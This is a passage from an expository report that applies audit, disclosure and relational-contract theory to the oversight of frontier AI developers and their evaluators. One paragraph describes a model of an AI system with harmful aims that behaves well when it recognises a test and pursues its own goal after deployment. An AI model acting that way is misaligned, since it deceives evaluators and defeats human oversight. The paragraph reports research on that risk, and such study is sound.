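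If the same pattern held for AI, the regulator would look hardest at the developers that reported the least danger, and developers of the most dangerous models would understate the danger the least. Reinganum and Wilde also compare groups that the agency can tell apart in advance, such as occupations with different chances of a high income. Groups with a better chance of a high income under-report more, and the agency checks them more. The AI counterpart might be companies with more computing power. The comparison is loose, though, because a tax bill rises smoothly with income, while the consequences of admitting a danger may become suddenly worse at a legal threshold.

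In these tax models the legislature has already fixed the tax and the fine. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, instead asks what contract a buyer should offer a supplier whose production costs are secret when the buyer cannot commit to auditing. The contract has to give the supplier a reason to comply and the buyer a reason to audit. A low-cost supplier still lies some of the time, and the buyer audits more often than it would if it could commit.

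Khalil's buyer also orders more from suppliers that report high costs than it would if it knew their costs, probably because some of them are lying and can produce cheaply, which makes a larger order worthwhile. A comparable AI regulator would grant wider permissions based on a report it knows may be false. That is harder to accept for safety than for purchasing, where a wrong guess only makes the buyer overpay.

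### Repairing the revelation principle

The revelation principle let the regulator replace any scheme with one direct question only because the regulator could commit to what would follow each answer. When the regulator cannot commit, the principle fails in its usual form.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that part of the revelation principle still holds when a regulator deals with one developer. The regulator can still ask the direct question, and the truth is still among the developer's best answers. But the developer may not always give it, as in the worked example, where a developer with an unsafe model does equally well by admitting it or lying, and admits it only 3/7 of the time.

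Bester and Strausz first assumed that the regulator sees the developer's report. Their later paper, *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2004), lets the two sides communicate through a device that can blur the message. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) works out what such a device should pass on. The developer privately tells the device the truth, and the device gives the regulator only a probability that the model is unsafe. Any decision that follows depends on that probability and not on the report itself.

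Doval and Skreta consider a regulator that can commit to its rules for the current period but not for later ones. They prove that a device that takes the developer's report and gives the regulator a belief about the developer can reproduce every equilibrium outcome that any other set of rules could produce. With this device, the developer always takes part and reports truthfully, and the belief is always correct given how the device works. As under the standard revelation principle, the developer must be willing to take part and tell the truth. The beliefs must also average out to the regulator's starting estimate, and the regulator must want to do what the rules prescribe when it holds a given belief. This last condition, called sequential rationality, replaces the regulator's promise to follow its rules in later periods.

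In the example, the device always shows "probably safe" when a developer reports a safe model. When a developer reports an unsafe one, it shows "unsafe" with probability 3/7 and "probably safe" with probability 4/7. The regulator knows these odds, so when it sees "probably safe" it concludes that the chance of danger is one in eight, which is just high enough for it to be willing to audit a quarter of those cases. A developer with an unsafe model expects to lose 10 whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. The regulator misses the same 86 models per 1,000 as before.

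Restating the old outcome this way lets the regulator search for a better device. In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) finds the best arrangement for a party that can audit but cannot commit by contract to how often it will do so. A mediator hears the report and picks a contract at random, and the auditing party sees the contract but never the report.

In the example, suppose the mediator sorts developers into three groups. Of the 800 developers that report a safe model, it clears 450 and marks 350 for audit. Of the 200 that report an unsafe model, it declares 150 unsafe, which makes each of them lose 10, and marks the other 50 for audit. The audit group then has 400 members, of which exactly one in eight is unsafe, so the regulator is willing to audit them all and finds all 50 unsafe ones. A developer with an unsafe model expects to lose 17.5 if it tells the mediator the truth (a 3/4 chance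 of losing 10 and a 1/4 chance of losing 40). If it claims its model is safe, it has a 7/16 chance of losing 40, which is also an expected loss of 17.5.

The regulator pays for 400 audits per 1,000 models, twice as many as under binding rules, and misses no offenders. It is willing to audit because the mediator has included some real offenders in the group.

This arrangement would be hard to defend in practice. A quarter of the developers that truthfully report an unsafe model to the mediator lose as much as a developer caught lying. The mediator must also keep the reports secret and follow its lottery exactly, so someone else has to make the commitment that the regulator could not. In the simpler two-signal version, the mediator holds truthful reports of 86 unsafe models that the regulator never sees. Few people would want a safety regulator to be kept ignorant by design, even if a seller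 may benefit from not learning too much about its customers.

*Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* proves that the 2001 result does not extend to relationships in which more than one agent has private information, even if the parties can pay each other in advance. Doval and Skreta's theorem also covers only one informed party. Neither result therefore applies to a regulator that must divide a fixed number of audits among several frontier developers with private information.

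### The ratchet effect

A regulator may keep its word about this year's audits and still use what it learns to set stricter rules next year. Developers that foresee this have a reason to hide information now. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It was familiar in centrally planned economies, where a manager who beat this year's target could expect a harder one next year. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, describe planners who revised a firm's incentive scheme based on its past performance.

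*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Tirole and Laffont, 1988) models the problem over two periods. A firm knows its own ability, but the regulator sees only the firm's cost or profit, which depends on both ability and hidden effort. The regulator cannot sign a contract for both periods. After the first period, it updates the terms, and the firm may accept them or quit. An able firm therefore has a reason to slack in the first period to look less able.

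In their working paper, Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal its ability. Firms of different ability produce the same results, which economists call pooling. When the regulator is only slightly unsure about the firm's ability, the best scheme involves a great deal of pooling. Generous first-period terms do not solve the problem, because a less able firm can accept them and then quit. A developer in a voluntary access agreement can similarly take credit for one friendly assessment and leave before the next.

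In the running example, suppose a developer known to have had an unsafe model faces stricter rules next year that cost it 6. Admitting to an unsafe model then costs 16 in total, and being caught lying costs 46, while an undetected lie still costs nothing. Even a regulator that keeps its promise about this year's audits must audit 16/46 of "safe" reports, or about 35%, instead of 25%. If the stricter rules cost the developer 60, the regulator must audit 70%.

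AI regulators could set off the ratchet without intending to. If a developer gives evaluators six weeks of access without trouble, it shows that it can manage six weeks, and the regulator may ask for ten in the next agreement. A company that quickly fixes a fault shows that the fix was easy. A regulator that demanded more in either case would be responding sensibly to good information, so a promise not to do so is hard to believe. The problem does not arise in Baron and Besanko's model of a long relationship, because their regulator is bound by its commitments throughout.

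### Handing the audits to an independent auditor

A regulator that doubts it will carry out dull audits can delegate them to someone who will. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) study a government that hands its audit policy to a manager and pays the manager by a simple formula based on publicly observable totals. They show that this can achieve everything full commitment would. The government does worse if it keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals.

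The arrangement works because the manager's interests differ from the government's. A manager whose pay depends on completing the planned audits does not mind that they find nothing.

A cruder version pays the auditor a bounty for each lie it finds. Suppose each audit costs the auditor 1 and the bounty is 41. The auditor is then willing to audit even when only one "safe" report in 41 is false, so just a tenth of developers with unsafe models lie. Out of 1,000 models, the auditor checks 205, catches five lies and misses 15. The bounties total 205, almost the same as the cost of 200 audits under binding rules.

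Delegation helps only if the manager's contract is harder to break than an announced policy. If the government can cancel the contract once the reports are in, it has the same temptation as before, because both sides could profit by agreeing to skip the audits and split the savings.

The auditor may also collude with the company it audits. The theory of such collusion usually starts from Jean Tirole's 1986 work on supervisors who can hide evidence in return for a side payment. In the example, a developer caught lying stands to lose 40, so it would pay almost 40 for the auditor's silence. An auditor that earns a bounty of 8 for each lie it reports would gain more by taking the bribe. A bounty of 41 would exceed any bribe the developer would offer, but if the penalty rose to 80, the bounty would have to rise above 80 too. Large bounties also give an auditor a reason to report lies that never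 happened.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, model an auditor who can collude with the company and a principal who cannot commit to auditing. The downside of collusion in their model is the risk that someone discovers it later. If the company can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, the auditor may be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. Khalil and Lawarree conclude that principals have reason to want independent external auditors.

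A company bribing an AI evaluator would more likely offer future access, further contracts or early notice of a new model than cash. Such favours are harder to prove, which lowers the risk of discovery that Khalil and Lawarree's argument depends on. A later section covers the evidence from experiments and field studies on how auditors behave when the audited company pays them.

### Announcing how hard the regulator will look

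*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies audit theory to AI companies' duty to delete personal data on request. A trained model can retain the influence of data that the company has erased from its storage. Machine unlearning techniques aim to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

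In the model, the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn the data. This is measured by epsilon, which limits how much the result may differ statistically from a model that never saw the data. An epsilon of zero means complete removal. The regulator, which Lin and colleagues call the auditor, chooses how many tests to run. Each test can miss a violation, but a single failed test leads to a fine and an order to unlearn properly. The regulator cares about fine revenue, the cost of tests and how well the company unlearns.

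Suppose the fine is 20 and each test costs 1. In the simplified equations, the regulator runs no tests if epsilon is 0.05 or less, because a violation would be too hard to detect. At an epsilon of about 0.14, it runs about seven tests and catches the company 63% of the time. At an epsilon of 1, three tests are enough to catch the company 95% of the time. A careless company can therefore face fewer tests than a fairly careful one.

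This leads to what Lin and colleagues call the unlearning audit paradox. As deletion requests increase, unlearning reduces the accuracy of the company's model more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. When fines and the number of requests are both high, the regulator can therefore run fewer tests. The researchers find this pattern consistent with more audits in some EU countries and less frequent ones in China, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two regions differ in many other ways.

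Lin and colleagues then compare undisclosed audits, where the company and the regulator choose at the same time, with disclosed audits, where the regulator announces the number of tests before the company acts. They prove that the regulator always does better with disclosed audits, because the announcement can change the company's behaviour.

Announcing how much it will test can benefit the regulator but lead to less thorough unlearning. If the regulator gives enough weight to revenue and costs compared with compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. If it cares more about compliance, it has no reason to announce fewer tests.

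The claim that announcing helps both sides rests on simulations, because the proof covers only the regulator's gain. Lin and colleagues calibrated how much unlearning reduces accuracy by training a small classifier with 7,850 parameters on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The largest gains came with a fine of 20, when announcing improved the regulator's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41% compared with undisclosed audits. The regulator's payoff adds money to a measure of compliance, so its percentage gain is hard to interpret.

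The people who asked for their data to be deleted are not players in this game. When announcing leads to fewer tests and weaker unlearning, the regulator and the company can both gain while these people lose. A frontier safety regulator would face the same question of whether an arrangement that benefits it and the company harms the public.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the regulator does what it said it would do. Once the company has acted, the regulator would usually prefer a different number of tests than it announced, just as the regulator in the worked example prefers to skip audits of honest reports. If the company doubted the announcement, it would behave as it does under undisclosed audits, and neither side would gain from the disclosure.

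## Theory: disclosure when the developer can stay silent or withdraw

In the worked example, developers could lie, and the regulator had to pay for audits to catch them. A developer that must support its claims with test logs or an evaluator's report cannot lie as easily, but it can still withhold information. It may refuse an audit, withdraw before publication or remove passages from the report. What the public learns depends on what it infers from the missing information.

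### Why hiding bad results should not work

Under some conditions, a developer gains nothing by leaving things out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify any. The buyer purchases more if the quality seems higher. Milgrom showed that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman, whose best-known paper on the subject appeared in 1981, with essentially the same proof.

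Suppose each frontier model has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can prove it through an evaluator. The public doesn't know the score, but knows that the developer does and can prove it. Each developer wants the public's estimate of its model's score to be as high as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, the public would estimate each score at 50. Developers with scores above 50 would do better by disclosing. Once they disclosed, the silent developers would all have scores of 50 or below, so the public would lower its estimate for them to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would now disclose too, and the estimate for the rest would fall to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer with a score above 0 has disclosed.

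Milgrom's proof is shorter. A developer can always reveal its exact score, so the public never estimates its score as lower than it is. Because the estimates must also be right on average, none can be too high either.

A vague report does not help the developer. If the developer discloses only that its model scored "at least 60", the public should conclude that the score was about 60, because a developer whose model scored 80 would have said so.

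The argument requires the public to notice when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes an extreme version of this, in which the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. He also studied a buyer who has time to examine only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. An evaluator who has two weeks and lets the developer choose ten of fifty test results should make the same assumption about the other forty.

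### Why some developers stay silent anyway

Economists have two main explanations for why companies keep bad news to themselves. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, attributes one to Verrecchia (1983), who assumed that disclosure is costly, and the other to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), who assumed that the audience does not know whether the company has any information.

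Suppose first that a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by disclosing, because disclosure delays a release or exposes a trade secret. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent, and the public estimates their scores at 10 on average. A developer with exactly 20 is indifferent, since it gets 20 minus 10 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. If the loss rises to 30, every developer below 60 stays silent, and if it reaches 50 or more, nobody discloses. Silence therefore reveals more about a developer when the loss is smaller. One way to reduce the loss is to provide a secure room in which evaluators can read documents without copying them.

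Disclosure costs do not explain every case of silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings, because investors cannot be sure that the managers have it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers without information cannot prove they have none, so sellers with bad information can pass as uninformed.

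In the AI example, suppose that disclosure is free but each developer has test results with probability 0.8. Developers without results lack them for reasons unrelated to safety, so they would score 50 on average. A developer with a low score stays silent and hopes the public will assume it has no results.

The cut-off score t is the one at which a developer does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t must equal the average score of all silent developers. This group consists of the 20% without results and those among the other 80% that score below t, whose average is t/2. The condition is therefore

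t = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × t/100),

which gives a cut-off of about 31. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, prove that in models of this kind exactly one cut-off satisfies the condition. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, it has a simple form: if s is the square root of the share of developers without results, the cut-off is 100 × s/(1 + s).

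| Chance that a developer has results | Cut-off, and the public's estimate of a silent developer | Developers without results, per 1,000 | Developers hiding results, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 500 | 207 |
| 80% | 31 | 200 | 247 |
| 95% | 18 | 50 | 174 |
| 99% | 9 | 10 | 90 |

Even a small doubt about whether a developer has results lets many developers withhold theirs. If only 10 in every 1,000 developers have no results, another 90 can still stay silent because outsiders can't tell them apart from those 10.

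This hurts developers that have no results. At 80%, the public estimates them at 31, although their average is 50. Developers hiding bad results also get an estimate of 31, although they average about 15. An honest developer that has not finished its tests therefore has good reason to want a public record of which tests each company has begun.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* covers a similar case, in which a test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish that seller from one whose test was inconclusive. This matters for AI because many evaluations of frontier models are inconclusive.

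### Silent exit and redaction

If developers can withdraw silently, the public faces the doubt that Dye described, about whether a silent developer has any results to disclose. Suppose an evaluator assesses 800 of 1,000 developers, and the other 200 never take part for reasons unrelated to safety. With silent withdrawal, 247 of the 800 withdraw after seeing their results, and the public cannot distinguish them from the 200. If the evaluator announces which developers have started an assessment, the public knows that a missing report means a withdrawal, and unravelling leads nearly all 800 to publish.

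Before it knows its results, a developer that takes part under a silent exit can expect an estimate of about 55, compared with 50 if exits are visible. But silent exits also lower the estimate for the 200 outsiders from 50 to 31. These figures assume that readers take the missing companies into account. If readers instead assume that an absent developer is average, every participant below 50 will leave, and the absent group will average only 33. A later section covers laboratory tests of whether audiences reason as the theory assumes.

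A silent exit is easier to notice in a small industry. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently, but METR named four participants, and anyone who follows frontier AI could list the few other companies it might have approached. A leading developer's absence from the named participants is almost as noticeable as an announced withdrawal, though a less prominent company can leave with little risk of being noticed.

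*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, an exit clause under which the developer can block publication of the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. The paper notes that publishing only such facts tells outsiders nothing about what the evaluators found. That is true if the parties agreed from the start to keep all findings private. But if the developer could have published the findings, its decision to block them is evidence that they were unfavourable.

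The same reasoning makes a visible refusal informative. Suppose an evaluator publicly asks for a result that a developer could provide at a cost of 10 points. If the developer refuses, the public can conclude that its score is below 20. If the request would cost 30 points, the public can conclude only that the score is below 60. Evaluators who want a refusal to be informative should therefore ask for something specific that the developer loses little by disclosing, such as the number of failed tests. A refusal to hand over model weights is less informative because a company may have many respectable reasons for it.

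Even when redactions are marked, a developer can use them to hide embarrassing passages. Suppose a report has 1,000 passages, and 200 contain real trade secrets that are no more or less flattering than the rest. If the developer can remove any passage without explanation, it removes the secrets and also the 247 most embarrassing of the other passages. The numbers are the same as in the previous example because the reader again cannot tell the secrets from the embarrassing passages. More than half of the redactions then cover something embarrassing. If the developer can delete text without leaving a mark, the reader does not know how many passages are missing.

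An evaluator who has read the full text can solve this by confirming that each redacted passage contains a secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests giving developers a limited period to request redactions and correct factual errors, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. METR's report includes a general statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This limits what the redactions can hide, as long as readers trust the evaluator's judgment of importance.

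### What an evaluator chooses to reveal

An evaluator that vouches for a developer acts as a certifier, and certifiers have their own reasons for saying little. In the best-known result on this, Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper on certification shows that a monopoly certifier does best by publishing almost nothing. In his model, the certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and each seller then decides whether to buy a certificate.

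In the AI example, the certifier could charge 50 and publish only that it had examined a developer. If the public assumes that any developer without a certificate has a score of 0, every developer buys one. The public then estimates each certified developer's score at 50, and the certifier collects that full value as its fee. Publishing the scores would only drive away developers with low scores. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a certifier that reveals more can attract the highest-quality sellers away from one that reveals less.

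Unlike Lizzeri's certifier, many AI evaluators want to publish accurate findings, and few set fees to extract as much as they can. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for future access has a similar reason to publish little that distinguishes good companies from bad ones. In its pilot, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The developer may also choose the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), a seller that does not yet know its product's quality can pay for a test and then decide whether to disclose the result. In equilibrium, the seller chooses the test and disclosure policy that give buyers the lowest estimate of quality when it stays silent. Dye's cut-off likewise minimizes the average score of silent developers. If 80% of developers have results, that average is 30.9 at the equilibrium cut-off, but it would be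 32.2 if developers hid only scores below 20 and 33.3 if they hid everything below 50.

DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. If the example used a pass mark of 31 instead of detailed scores, a developer that passed would get an estimate of 65.5, the average of the detailed scores above 31. Before the test, the developer expects the same result either way, so it has no reason to pay for detail. A developer that announces only that its model stayed below a danger threshold may therefore be following an ordinary commercial incentive. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass, which would also save money on tests. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but to increase its revenue, and fewer sellers take the test.

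### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Mandatory disclosure, the obvious remedy for selective silence, helps the public when developers already have the results, but it also changes which results they choose to obtain. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), the seller tests its product and discloses the result unless disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose that a test costs the developer the equivalent of 5 points and that disclosure is voluntary. Even if the public believed that nobody tests and estimated every silent developer at 50, a developer could gain by testing. It would disclose a score above 50 and hide a lower one, which would raise the public's estimate to 62.5 on average. The gain of 12.5 points exceeds the cost, so every developer tests. The public then knows that silent developers have results, and unravelling leads them to disclose these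 results.

Now suppose that the law requires developers to publish all results and that nobody can evade it. A silent developer must not have tested, so the public estimates it at 50. Testing also leads to an average estimate of 50 but costs 5, so without the right to hide bad results, nobody tests.

Whether this is a loss depends on how the information can be used. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that only reveals a product's value early from information that can increase it. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. In the example, suppose a test also allows the developer to repair faults, which raises its average score from 50 to 60. The developer would then gain 10 at a cost of 5, so it would test even if it had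 to publish everything.

This reassurance is weaker for frontier models, because much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on people who never buy it. If customers care little about that harm, a developer gains too little from repairs to justify the tests that would show what needs repair. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, begin with firms that are not liable for the harm their products cause. They find that these firms learn more about risks if they may keep silent, which can make voluntary disclosure better for society than mandatory disclosure.

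The developer may also have some idea of the result before it tests. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers usually do, since they have watched the model throughout training. A developer that expects a bad result may avoid the test, but if the public can see that it avoided the test, people may draw the same conclusion as they would from a refusal.

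Enforcement involves the same trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that may be caught and fined for concealing information. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also makes the firm search for less information. An AI regulator could respond by requiring specific tests as well as the publication of results. Developers could then no longer avoid disclosure in the easiest way, by not testing, but they could still run a required test without much effort to draw out the model's abilities. They have less room to do so if an outside evaluator runs the test.

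This reasoning also gives a reason to allow silent withdrawal, because joining an assessment is a way to acquire information. If withdrawals are visible, a developer that doesn't know its score expects the public to estimate it at 50 whether or not it joins, so even a small cost will keep it out. If it can withdraw silently and the public thinks 80% of developers took part, it can expect an estimate of 55 if it joins and 31 if it stays out. The evaluator gets more participants and more published results, although the worst results stay hidden.

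### When the regulator's promises add nothing

The previous section showed how much a regulator loses when it cannot commit to its rules. That loss can disappear when evidence is verifiable. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; published in the American Economic Review in 2017) compares two ways of rewarding someone for evidence. In one, the person who sets the reward chooses it after seeing the evidence. In the other, this person commits in advance to a reward for each kind of evidence. Under the paper's conditions, both lead to the same outcome.

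In their example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. With probability one-half he has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability one-quarter he has good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. Otherwise he has bad evidence, such as a rejection letter, and is worth 30. If the dean makes no promises, a professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90. The others show nothing, and the dean pays them their average worth of 50.

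The dean gains nothing by promising a reward for bad evidence to separate the two silent groups. The professor would show a rejection letter only if it earned him at least as much as silence, so the dean would have to pay a professor worth 30 at least as much as one worth 60, which is the opposite of what the dean wants. No promise gives the dean a better result than making none.

Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the result to several people competing for the same thing, such as departments that want a single job slot. They conclude that the decision-maker gains nothing from the power to commit. A regulator deciding which of several developers may release a model first would be in a similar position, provided that each developer's private information is unrelated to the others' and the developers can prove what they know.

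Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent in criminal trials. American juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to answer against him, whereas English law has allowed this in some cases since 1994. Their result supports allowing it, because the best policy a court could commit to would count silence against the defendant. By this logic, a regulator should not promise to ignore a developer's refusal to provide evidence.

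The dean, however, only wants to set the right salary. A safety regulator also wants to learn about a fault so that someone can repair it, and this makes commitment valuable again. The dean could promise to pay 50 both for bad evidence and for none. The professor would then lose nothing by showing the rejection letter, and the dean would learn the truth without paying more. Without a binding promise, the dean would pay 30 after seeing the letter, so the professor would hide it. Likewise, a developer will volunteer a bad test result only if it trusts the regulator to treat it no worse than if it had stayed silent.

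AI audit evidence also fails several of the formal conditions. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that evidence proves something definite about the person who shows it. A test that brings out a dangerous ability proves that the model has it, but a clean test proves much less. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator and an AI system that may have harmful aims. The system gets 0 if the evaluator does not deploy it and 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. If it can tell a test from deployment, it behaves well in the test and takes its preferred action once deployed. If it cannot, it has to behave the same way in both, so the test reveals how it will act. Unless evaluators can rule out that the model recognises tests, developers of safe and unsafe models can show the same clean result. Developers of safe models then cannot prove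 that their models are safe, so the public has less reason to treat a developer's silence as a bad sign.

A second assumption is that people can present all their evidence, without time limits. Evaluators with a few weeks of access cannot take in all the evidence, and security concerns prevent developers from showing some of it.

Hart and colleagues' result also requires every professor to want the highest salary possible, whatever his evidence. Developers may not fit this condition, since they may want to appear capable to investors but not so capable that they trigger stricter rules. In a variant of the salary example, professors with no evidence and with bad evidence are equally common, and one with bad evidence wants a salary close to 50. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none, this professor prefers 30 and reveals his evidence. The dean would rather pay the other professor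 60 than 75, so the arrangement works only if the promise is binding.

These models assume that the evidence already exists, so they do not cover a developer's decision not to test. They also assume that checking the evidence costs nothing. Ben-Porath and colleagues caution that some of their results do not carry over when the decision-maker has to pay to verify a claim, so a regulator that must pay for its audits still faces the problem described in the previous section.

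Some audit evidence fits the assumptions better than model evaluations do. An evaluator can read in full the computing records, incident logs and emails approving a release, and developers often keep these for other reasons. If outsiders know that a developer has such records, it will struggle to give an innocent reason for refusing to show them, and a regulator can act on the refusal without having made a special promise to do so.

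## Theory: agreements that no court enforces

When a developer refuses to show records that it must have, outsiders can draw conclusions from the refusal, but they usually cannot make it hand the records over, because most access agreements are voluntary. A court could enforce a fee or a confidentiality clause, but it would struggle to judge whether a developer had cooperated in good faith, and the model would probably be on the market before the court ruled. Developers that keep their promises do so mostly because they want the arrangement to continue.

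*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) analyzes agreements in which each party decides alone whether to continue. A party stops if and only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain, in present value, by continuing. No outsider decides whether anyone has broken the agreement, assesses damages or imposes penalties.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call such informal agreements relational contracts. They also fill gaps in formal contracts. One contract between General Motors and its main union ran to 1,700 pages and still left important matters to informal understandings. An access agreement has gaps too, such as how quickly staff must answer an evaluator's questions. Informal promises can cover these matters because only the two parties need to see what happened, whereas a formal contract needs proof a court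 would accept. An evaluator often knows a developer is stalling long before it can prove this to a court.

### When a promise holds

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by refusing access once, perhaps because it could then release a model on schedule. The agreement is worth 2 to it in each period between assessments, because customers and insurers trust a developer that has one. If the developer refuses, the evaluator never deals with it again, and the developer loses the 2 in every later period.

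The discount factor, δ, is what a gain one period from now is worth today, as a fraction of the same gain received at once. The later periods are together worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

so the discount factor must be at least 10/12, or 0.83. Baker and colleagues write their condition with an interest rate instead. In the example, the rate can be at most 20% per period, because 2 a period is then worth 2/0.2 = 10.

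Evaluators do not notice every breach. A developer might swap in a weaker model without saying so. If others notice only half of all breaches, a developer that breaches loses on average only half of the agreement's future value, and the discount factor must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, for the agreement to hold. In general, if g is the gain from refusing, v the value of the agreement per period and p the chance that others notice, the discount factor must be at least g/(g + pv).

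| Case | Gain from refusing | Value of the agreement per period | Breaches noticed | Lowest discount factor at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10 | 2 | All | 0.83 |
| Some breaches stay hidden | 10 | 2 | Half | 0.91 |
| A bigger release is at stake | 30 | 2 | All | 0.94 |
| Customers care more about audits | 10 | 5 | All | 0.67 |
| Customers care less about audits | 10 | 0.5 | All | 0.95 |

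*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a general result for two parties who repeat the same contract indefinitely. If everyone can see without error whether either party broke the contract, mutual compliance is an equilibrium when the parties are patient enough. They may not reach it, because mutual distrust is usually an equilibrium too. A developer that expects the evaluator to walk away anyway has no reason to comply.

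The argument also assumes that the relationship has no known end. If both sides knew which assessment would be the last, the developer would have nothing to lose by refusing it. Its conduct in the second-to-last assessment would then have no effect on the last, so it would refuse both, and so on back to the first. A fixed-term access agreement therefore depends on a real prospect of renewal.

### What makes the future count for less

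The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will still exist in the next period, since in models like that of Baker and colleagues the parties may cease to exist at a random date.

A race for a decisive lead can greatly lower the chance that public trust will still matter to a developer at the next assessment. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance that someone will win the race before then, and believes that public trust will be worth nothing to it afterwards, its discount factor is at most 0.8. The promise then fails even if the developer is otherwise perfectly patient.

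A change of ownership has a similar effect, because a new owner may feel no obligation to keep an informal promise. In the example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep its word. If there is also a 10% chance per period that a new owner will drop the agreement whatever the developer does now, the developer's effective discount factor falls to 0.81, just below the minimum needed for it to keep its word.

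If the founders sell half their shares before a breach comes to light, the buyers bear half the damage to the company's reputation. The founders then need a discount factor of 0.91 to keep the promise, the same as if half of all breaches went unnoticed. The gain from hiding a bad finding is also likely to be larger than usual just before a sale. But a sale can strengthen the promise if investors ask about audits, because their interest makes the agreement more valuable.

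An evaluator mostly cannot observe how well a developer would do without its approval. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies a party that privately knows how well it would do without the relationship. If that party sets the terms, it has an incentive to understate its alternatives so that its promises look more credible, and then to renege. A developer could likewise exaggerate how much it needs an evaluator's approval. Its public praise for outside testing is therefore weak evidence that it will keep an agreement.

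### Alternatives, and who owns the findings

The condition depends on how much better the agreement is than the best fallback. Suppose a developer that falls out with a strict evaluator can hire a lenient one, whose reports are worth 1.5 per period to the developer. Only 0.5 of the original 2 then depends on keeping the promise, so the discount factor must be at least 0.95. Baker and colleagues likewise find that, for firms, even a mediocre alternative can make a better agreement impossible to sustain.

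Their condition combines both sides' temptations to break the agreement. The gap between the largest and smallest payments that the parties promise each other cannot exceed the present value of what they would lose by falling back on the alternative. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that under such a limit the best reward scheme has only two levels, the largest credible bonus for a good result and the smallest for a bad one. By this reasoning, a long scale of mild rebukes for uncooperative developers would waste the little credibility that an access agreement has.

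Ownership also affects how easily promises are kept. In Baker and colleagues' model, a supplier makes a good for a buyer, who promises a bonus if it turns out well. A buyer who owns the good from the start can keep it and refuse the bonus. If the supplier owns it, a buyer who refuses the bonus must still pay at least what the good would fetch elsewhere. But a supplier who owns the good also has a reason to raise its value to other buyers, even if this doesn't benefit the buyer it is working for. Which arrangement makes promises easier to keep depends on the case.

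In an access agreement, the evaluator's findings are the nearest equivalent of this good. A developer that owns them can use them to repair its model and then block the publication it had promised. If the evaluator owns them, it can publish when the developer breaks its promise. However, the evaluator might then spend its time on findings that attract attention but matter little for safety.

### The evaluator's need for future access

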